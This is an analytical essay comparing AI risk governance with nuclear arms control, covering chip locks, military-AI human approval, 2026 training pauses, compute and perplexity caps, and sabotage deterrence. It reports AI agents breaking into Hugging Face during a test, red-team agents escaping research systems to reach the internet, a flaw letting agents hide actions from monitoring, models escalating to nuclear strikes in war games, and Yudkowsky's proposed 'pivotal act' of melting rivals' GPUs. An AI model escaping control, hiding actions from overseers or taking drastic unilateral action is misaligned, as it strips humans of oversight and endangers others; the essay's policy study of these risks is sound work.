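
The closest counterpart to a coded lock would be one built into the chips that run AI models. Under one kind of proposal, an advanced chip would work at full speed only while it held a valid licence, a coded message from a regulator that expires after a set time or amount of computing. A smuggled chip would stop being useful when its licence ran out. Someone who stole a copy of a model would still need licensed chips, or older ones without the lock, to run it.

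American legislation is less ambitious. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require a way to check the location of exported advanced chips. That would help officials find smuggled chips but would not disable them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the act among three bills that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports.

A permissive action link blocks only the unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. A licensing lock on a chip would block all unlicensed computing, whether for a medical study or a hacking tool, because the chip does the same arithmetic for both. A regulator could use the lock to control who computes and how much, but not to find out what the chips were doing.

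Deciding who holds the code is also harder. If Washington issued the licences for chips in China, it could shut down Chinese businesses in a trade dispute, so Beijing would have a strong reason to refuse such chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was already ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it can buy under American export rules, because it was building its own chip industry. He thought that industry was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As Chinese chips improved, a lock on American chips would cover less of the world's computing.

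### Human approval of military decisions

De-alerting adds time before a launch, and a rule requiring human approval could do the same for weapons that use AI. On 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", a narrower rule that would let AI take smaller actions on its own. According to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump more generally that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

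Experiments give some support for such a rule. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which five language models played the leaders of rival countries. All five escalated the conflicts. Violent or nuclear actions were rare, but most of the models chose them at least occasionally. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour. These were text games played by models that are now out of date, so they are weak evidence of how often a real system would do this.

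Human approval helps only if the person has time to think and some information that doesn't come from the AI system. In the false alarms of June 1980, officers followed their checklists even though the sensors showed no attack. If an AI system recommends 60 strikes an hour, an officer who has to approve each one has a minute per decision. The American military is using AI to speed up its commanders' decisions, and Fujimoto and Benz report that it plans to connect nuclear command to the same network.

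Neither country could easily check whether the other was keeping to the Shenzhen understanding, a weakness it shares with the 1994 agreement to aim missiles at the ocean. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could tell a permitted missile from a banned one by measuring the neutrons its warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz argue that there is no comparable test for AI. A drone that waits for human approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software change could turn one into the other.

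### The training pauses of 2026

AI companies have also paused their own work, at different stages of training. The two main stages are pretraining and reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

| Company | Dates | What stopped | Trigger | What followed |
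|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | The attack on Hugging Face; early evidence of Astra's hacking ability | Its largest planned run, also on hold, restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training and other work with its most capable models | A research model got limited internet access through a configuration error | Reinforcement learning and internal use resumed |
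| Anthropic | November to January, at least six weeks | Pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to the company | Smaller research projects continue; the company may extend the delay |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources into safety in August. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws and wrong settings that let them reach the internet, and engineers fixed both before training resumed.

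On 22 October, two outside evaluators, METR and the safety research group Redwood Research, described further weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

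Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November. Amodei said that the company wanted to protect its weights better against theft and improve alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour fits what people intend. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that he will extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory by January. The company is moving more than 100 employees to this work, on top of the dozens it had already moved. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that, according to Amodei, the research that continues will make up for some of the lost time.

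Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week pause would use up half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. On those figures, American competitors are the larger obstacle to a longer pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because Amodei doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first.

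### Pauses that outsiders cannot check

A training pause resembles de-alerting because the company keeps what it has but adds time before the next dangerous step. The pause does not protect against models already in use, just as taking one missile off alert does nothing about the others.

The larger difference is that an AI pause can end faster and less visibly. Putting disabled missiles back on alert takes hours or longer, and some of the work is visible from outside. A company can restart a training run from a keyboard. OpenAI resumed on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, so for three weeks anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the pause was still in force. Of the Cold War measures, a voluntary pause is therefore most like the unverified promises of 1991.

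Some checks are starting to appear. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies that signed a voluntary White House accord in September have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to aim for a board review of their compliance by 31 January 2027. The auditors will monitor model safety, but someone with that access could also see whether a training run was under way. Anthropic also sold shares to the public in November, so a false statement about its plans could bring lawsuits from investors. These checks might satisfy another American company, but a Chinese one would have little reason to trust an auditor hired by its rival.

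An unverified pause still benefits the company that makes it. OpenAI's repairs lowered the risk from its own agents whether or not anyone believed that training had stopped. But a rival can't safely slow down in return unless it can verify the pause. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole industry deliberately. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

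### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

A cap on training compute would limit the number of arithmetic operations a company may use to train one model. The European Union and California already have compute thresholds, but these trigger extra duties, such as testing and reporting, and don't forbid larger models. The European Union presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's law on frontier models applies above 10^26.

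A cap on computing power would be easier to check than a promise about behaviour, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make the advanced ones. Hatz reports that many proposals treat chips the way arms control treats enriched uranium. Chip factories could register each chip they sell. Satellite images and electricity records would reveal large data centres, where inspectors could compare the chips with the register. Companies could also keep records of their training runs, and inspectors could repeat small parts of a run to check them.

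The number of chips sets an upper limit on training. If a chip carries out 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, which is 100,000 chips working for a month or 10,000 working for most of a year. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling, a 100,000-chip site would draw 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. An inspector could find it far more easily than a 10,000-chip site, which would draw only 14 megawatts.

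Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation, and most of them do harmless work. Counting them shows only how much training a country could do, whereas a warhead count gives the number of weapons it has. Baker, a researcher in Hatz's review, nevertheless argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying a nuclear one if governments focus on chips and prepare the methods in advance.

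The nearest thing so far to an international cap on computing power is American export policy, which limits China's access to chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The dispute was still unresolved when Trump and Xi met three days later (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Boudreaux and colleagues warn that rivals won't accept an arrangement that locks in one country's advantage. They point to the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected for that reason. China might find a cap easier to accept if it also bound American companies.

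### How a fixed cap wears away

A fixed limit on compute becomes looser over time because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. A limit of 1,550 warheads, by comparison, allows about as much destruction in its tenth year as in its first. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of five to 14 months. That is equivalent to efficiency improving about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

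If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after T years a fixed cap allows training equivalent to g^T times the original. The table shows a slow rate, a rate near the central estimate and one slightly above the range. The last column starts from the 100,000 chips that could finish the original run in a month.

| Yearly improvement | Training permitted after 2 years | After 3 years | Chips needed for the original performance after 2 years |
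|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.2 times | 5.8 times | 31,000 |
| Threefold | 9 times | 27 times | 11,000 |
| Sixfold | 36 times | 216 times | 2,800 |

To hold capability steady at the threefold rate, governments would have to cut the cap to a ninth of its original level within two years. Inspection would also become harder each year, even if everyone obeyed the rules, because governments would have to find much smaller data centres. After two years, 11,000 chips could produce a model that once needed 100,000.

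The erosion might be slower than this, because researchers test new methods by training models, and a cap that also limited their experiments would slow the improvements. It could also be faster if AI systems do more of the research. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR staff member who, writing in a personal capacity, argued that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from more efficient use of compute, and that compute alone is therefore a poor measure for setting the pace.

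### Limits on how well a model predicts

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on what a model has learned. He would use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers usually give its natural logarithm, called the loss, which is 0.69 here. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree not to cross certain levels until they can understand and monitor their models better. The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports the idea.

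Efficiency gains don't loosen this kind of limit, but companies can't yet compare their figures directly. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,040. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.65. A limit of 0.70 would stop only the second. Dividing total loss by the number of letters would remove this difference, and an outside body could test every model on the same text.

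Loss also measures only pretraining. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.2 scored little better on OpenAI's graph than GPT-4, a model almost three years older, even though GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of that progress came from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, so a limit set at GPT-4's level would have missed it. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki by publishing his own company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks a limit would also need other measures.

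In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support such a limit if a competent third party enforces it. They want auditors to read the training code and data, since a company could make a model look weaker than it is. Their main concern is that efficiency discoveries would accumulate unused until someone broke the limit or governments lifted it, whereas a fixed compute cap would let developers use them gradually. If efficiency tripled each year, a company that broke the limit after two years could train its next model nine times as efficiently as when the limit began, and would quickly catch up with where it would have been without the limit. The discoveries could also leak to rivals who never accepted the limit. They still expect the delay to be worthwhile, because safety researchers could use the extra time and developers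 might lift the limit gradually.

Companies could abandon any of these limits under commercial pressure, so Amodei wants Congress to make some of them law. As Mathur describes the proposal, regulators could block the training, internal use or sale of a model that posed unacceptable risks. The proposal would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better ones. Larsen and colleagues would go further and limit research into more efficient pretraining. That would address the stored progress directly, but this research would be harder to inspect than a large data centre, because a small team can test many ideas with a modest number of chips.

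## Whether AI risk could be managed indefinitely

Governments have lived with nuclear weapons since 1945 without setting a date for getting rid of them. Someone who wants to treat AI the same way, keeping the technology and holding the yearly risk of catastrophe low for as long as it exists, has to believe four things:

- At least part of the danger is a state risk, which returns every year.
- Safety measures can lower that risk.
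- The reductions keep up with whatever makes the risk grow.
- The institutions behind the measures last as long as the danger does.

If all of this is true, the cumulative risk could stay within a limit that people accept, such as 1% a century, or about 0.01% a year. Otherwise, people need a way to end the danger or avoid creating it.

### One attempt or a danger every year

The danger of misuse returns every year for as long as capable models exist, but the danger of losing control of AI may not recur in the same way. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry about AI systems that do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year, and people might get only one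 chance to keep control.

That is a transition risk, and Hendrycks and colleagues judge it by a standard from the Manhattan Project. Before the first atomic test, some physicists feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, set the highest acceptable chance of this at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments in an AI race would accept a risk of 10% or more to avoid falling behind a rival.

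Postponing a transition creates something like a state risk, because somebody may attempt the transition in any year. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that some company or government lets AI systems build their successors without restraint, and a 20% chance that such an attempt ends in catastrophe. The yearly risk is then 1%. If an attempt that avoids catastrophe ends the danger, the cumulative risk can never exceed 20%. If others keep trying anyway, the chance of catastrophe over five attempts is 67%.

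The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that misaligned AI poses any risk of catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call the risk "speculative", meaning that it may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. No measurement could settle the chance of a nuclear war in the same way.

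Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to weed out dangerous systems, because a company tries a system on small tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its makers would switch it off and redesign it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 counts against this argument, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test, before anyone had trusted them with anything important. But the damage was small and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards afterwards, which is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to learn. Misuse and accidents of this kind can recur every year, so the danger is at least partly a state risk. An attempt to build superintelligence can be managed year after year only by preventing it.

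### What the forecasts measure

Experts have no agreed estimate of the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe. The best-known forecasts estimate the risk by a distant date or give no date. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median AI expert answered 12% and the median superforecaster about 2%. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

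The experts' 12% is about 0.16% a year if the risk is spread evenly over 78 years. If the whole danger falls within one decade, it is 1.3% a year during that decade and zero otherwise. The forecast fits a state risk and a transition risk equally well, so we can't tell from it whether there is a yearly risk to manage. Both questions also set a much higher threshold than the one used here, so they would exclude an attack that killed five million people.

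Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on such probability estimates. They argue that a sound estimate needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. AI catastrophe has neither, so estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They would choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI turns out to be right. This is a sensible way to choose between policies, but it can't show whether the yearly risk is below 0.01%, which a government would need to know at least roughly if it planned to live with the danger forever.

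### Whether measures lower the risk

In the second of his essays on pacing, Amodei argues that the risk from building AI depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for future ones.

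Narayanan and Kapoor think that training a model to refuse harmful requests will always work poorly against misuse, because whether a request is harmful often depends on context the model doesn't have. A marketing department and a fraudster might ask for the same persuasive email. They would rely mainly on defences at the points where attacks arrive, such as email filters, secure browsers and checks on people who buy dangerous biological materials. They also want defenders to have powerful AI. Google, for example, has added language models to the tools it uses to find flaws in open-source software.

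Nonproliferation policies limit how many groups can obtain powerful AI. Some people oppose these policies because, if thousands of businesses relied on the same few models, one flaw could expose them all, much as computer worms once spread through machines running Microsoft Windows. Hendrycks and colleagues favour nonproliferation because they think attackers have a strong advantage in bioterrorism and in attacks on critical infrastructure.

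Each side is probably right about different targets, because ordinary software is much quicker to repair than a power station's old equipment or a population's defences against a new virus. Keeping dangerous abilities away from terrorists is therefore more useful in biology than in ordinary software. Both sides support screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that the companies making it can refuse to produce known pathogens. Hendrycks and colleagues also concede that nonproliferation is a temporary defence that gives governments time to build stronger ones.

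Both views therefore rely on resilience, a society's ability to limit the harm when something goes wrong. In his slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sums up the world's readiness for catastrophic AI risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) acknowledges that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience.

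### A risk that keeps growing

Nuclear weapons spread slowly, to nine countries in eight decades. AI capabilities spread much faster, so a measure that works today may have to cover far more users in ten years.

Suppose the yearly risk is 1%, and governments and companies adopt a package of measures that cuts it tenfold, to 0.1%. They then add nothing new. Meanwhile capable models become cheaper and more groups can run them, which raises the risk by 20% a year. After n years the yearly risk is

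0.1% × 1.2^n

It returns to 1% when 1.2^n = 10, which happens after ln 10 / ln 1.2, or 12.6 years.

| Years after the cut | Yearly risk | Cumulative risk since the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0 |
| 5 | 0.25% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.62% | 2.6% |
| 15 | 1.5% | 7.0% |
| 20 | 3.8% | 17% |

The package is still extremely valuable, because without it the cumulative risk over the same 20 years would be 87%. But its protection is temporary. Even a package that cut the risk a hundredfold would work for only twice as long, about 25 years.

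To do better, governments and companies have to keep finding improvements. If the risk would otherwise grow by a proportion g each year, and new measures remove a proportion r, the risk changes by a factor of (1 + g) × (1 − r). It stays level when

r = g / (1 + g)

With growth of 20%, r has to be 16.7%. The table shows the effect of other rates, starting from a yearly risk of 0.1%.

| New reduction each year | Change in the yearly risk | Cumulative risk over a century |
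|---|---|---|
| None | Rises by 20% a year | Almost 100% |
| 10% | Rises by 8% a year | Almost 100% |
| 16.7% | Stays level | 9.5% |
| 20.8% | Falls by 5% a year | 2.0% |
| 25% | Falls by 10% a year | 1.0% |

If the risk grows by 20% a year, even a serious effort that removes 10% of it every year only delays its return to 1% until the thirtieth year. Keeping the risk constant would require another tenfold reduction every 12.6 years. If nuclear risk fell to between a half and a tenth of its level over the three decades after 1962, it fell by 2% to 7% a year, and Cold War measures were probably responsible for less than half of that. An effort of that size could at best keep up with growth of about 3% a year, which requires new reductions of 2.9% a year, so it could not keep up with 20%.

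Nobody knows the real growth rate. It could be far above 20%, because the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by more than half each year. It could also be lower, because very few people who gain access to a capable model want to kill millions, and because defenders gain access too. Growth that comes only from the spread of a capability must also stop once everyone who wants that capability has it. If the risk stopped growing after five years, it would settle at 0.25% a year, or 22% a century. That is too high to accept indefinitely, but it would leave time for further measures.

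### What could slow the growth

Companies might learn from small failures before they have large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor give self-driving cars as an example. Waymo introduced its cars cautiously and had the best safety record, while its rival Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. People learned quickly because a crash is easy to see and to trace to the car. They learned much more slowly from social media, where researchers still argue about what harm the recommendation systems cause.

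Some AI incidents are noticed much sooner than others. Hugging Face noticed the July attack within days, but Australia did not learn for 84 days that an agent had opened its Medicare files. If AI systems become better at hiding their mistakes, companies may report fewer incidents while the risk rises, and governments could mistake the drop in reports for success. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem, and that developers have an advantage because they can examine a system from inside. That may be right for systems that companies can test many times. Hendrycks and colleagues object that nobody can repeatedly test the later stages of a process in which AI systems build better ones, because one of the tests might itself be the disaster.

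AI could strengthen defences as fast as it strengthens attacks. This would keep the risk down only if the people who run hospitals, water systems and laboratories adopted the new defences every year, because attackers could target any places that fell behind.

The small number of chip makers also helps. Hendrycks and colleagues describe Taiwan as the West's only source of the most advanced AI chips, which makes it much easier to track who receives them. They note that China has been spending as much each year on its own chip industry as the United States provided under the entire CHIPS Act. A second independent supply would make tracking harder. Falling training costs would too, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that governments would need increasingly harsh restrictions to keep capabilities contained.

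Governments also react slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. If a law takes three years to pass and the risk grows by 20% a year, the risk is 73% higher when the law takes effect than when drafting began. Giving a regulator standing powers to tighten its rules without a new law would avoid much of this delay.

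On balance, the belief that reductions can outpace growth is the weakest part of the case for managing AI risk indefinitely. They could, because both rates depend on what people do, but this would require a permanent effort at a pace that nuclear safety never reached.

### Deterrence by sabotage

An arrangement for managing AI also has to survive changes of government, trade disputes and wars. Hendrycks and colleagues think one is already forming without a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state has reason to fear a rival's race towards superintelligence whether the rival keeps control of the system or loses it, so it would sabotage the project. It could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training, then attack the data centre's cooling or power, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. A government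 that expects this response has little reason to start the race.

Protecting a project would be difficult, because an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make their escalation steps clear, build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections.

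Sabotage would add a risk of its own. Suppose one serious attack on a data centre happens every ten years, and each has a 1% chance of leading to a nuclear war. This adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk, ten times the limit of 0.01%. The threat of sabotage would also make mistakes more dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough for an attack to pass as an ordinary fault. Engineers who constantly expect sabotage might also make the opposite mistake and blame an ordinary fault on an attack. If AI agents escaped from an American test and broke into a Chinese data centre, Beijing could easily mistake the accident for deliberate American sabotage.

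The threat works only while dangerous projects are large enough to find, so cheaper training would weaken it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the standoff "is not meant to persist for decades". They hope the wealth AI creates will improve relations between the great powers. States could then develop superintelligence slowly and under joint supervision, accepting only a very small risk and sharing the benefits.

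### A long halt or an extra year

In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that thinks superintelligence is likely to kill everyone, proposed a treaty to prevent anyone from building it too early. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using today's AI. The restrictions would have no fixed end date and would last until development could continue safely.

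Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it. Each side would also suspect the other of continuing in secret. Their objection is weaker against a treaty that tracks chips, but governments would still have to agree to one. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a common interest in stopping the spread of the bomb. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean.

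Governments would also have to manage a halt. They would have to tighten the treaty's limits as training became more efficient, and the danger from existing models would remain. The advantage of a halt is that the level of capability would be known and defenders would have time to catch up.

Amodei (2026) asks for much less time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* argues that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on alignment. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. After the attack on Hugging Face, he warned that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet and cause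 hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

His plan has three parts: external evaluators inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he opposes any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States and its allies.

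The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this is too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, agrees that the risk could become very small, but thinks this would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he concludes that such a slowdown probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as competition allowed.

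Lifland also estimates how much time the current proposals would gain. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| A 60- to 90-day wait before companies use a much stronger model to improve later ones | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research; 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| A 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying out | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
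| Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |

The six-week delay gains so little time because the company's other research continues. If these estimates are roughly right, Amodei's waiting period would provide only a fraction of the year or two he says is needed. His full proposal might gain more, because it would let a regulator lengthen the wait substantially and includes powers to block dangerous models.

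Amodei and Lifland disagree about how long the dangerous period will last, but both treat it as a period that can end. Neither proposes a permanent standoff like the one governments accepted with nuclear weapons. Even if they are right about alignment, slowing down does not end the danger of misuse, which would still have to be managed after the transition.

### Ending the danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argued that the first group to build a powerful AI it can control must use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. He called this a "pivotal act" and gave the example of melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI models. He reasoned that one careful group achieves little if a careless one builds the same thing a few months later. He has since called for a worldwide halt, which wouldn't require such an AI.

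The AI researcher Andrew Critch replied in 2022 with *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, which argued that the case for forcibly shutting down all other projects is flawed and that the plan harms the institutions that adopt it. A company known to be preparing to disable its rivals' computers would give every other company a reason to hurry and every government a reason to attack it first. The plan also assumes that the company's own AI would be powerful enough to act worldwide and safe enough to trust, so the company would already have survived the most dangerous part of the transition, probably while racing other companies.

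Critch agrees that the world may need to change course. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggests that many people and institutions do this through many separate acts. Compared with a single irreversible act, this takes more coordination but less extreme risk-taking, and it leaves room to correct mistakes. But it is slower, and the institutions may not finish in time if AI capability spreads quickly.

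More generally, Bostrom and Ord want the danger to end because any yearly risk that never falls eventually makes catastrophe almost certain. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a technology that lets small groups cause mass destruction. He argues that civilisation could stabilise itself against it only with policing that can stop almost any individual and global governance that can restrain states. But that policing would have to work every year, and a tyrant could take it over, so Bostrom's solution is also a form of indefinite management, with its own yearly risk of failure.

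Ord's existential security allows some continuing danger, as long as the total risk over all future time is low. A permanent ban, a perfectly safe AI or a yearly risk that keeps shrinking could achieve that. If the yearly risk started at 0.1% and fell by 5% a year, the chance of catastrophe over all time would be about 2%. In the growth model above, that 5% yearly fall would require new measures to remove 20.8% of the risk every year for as long as the technology kept spreading.
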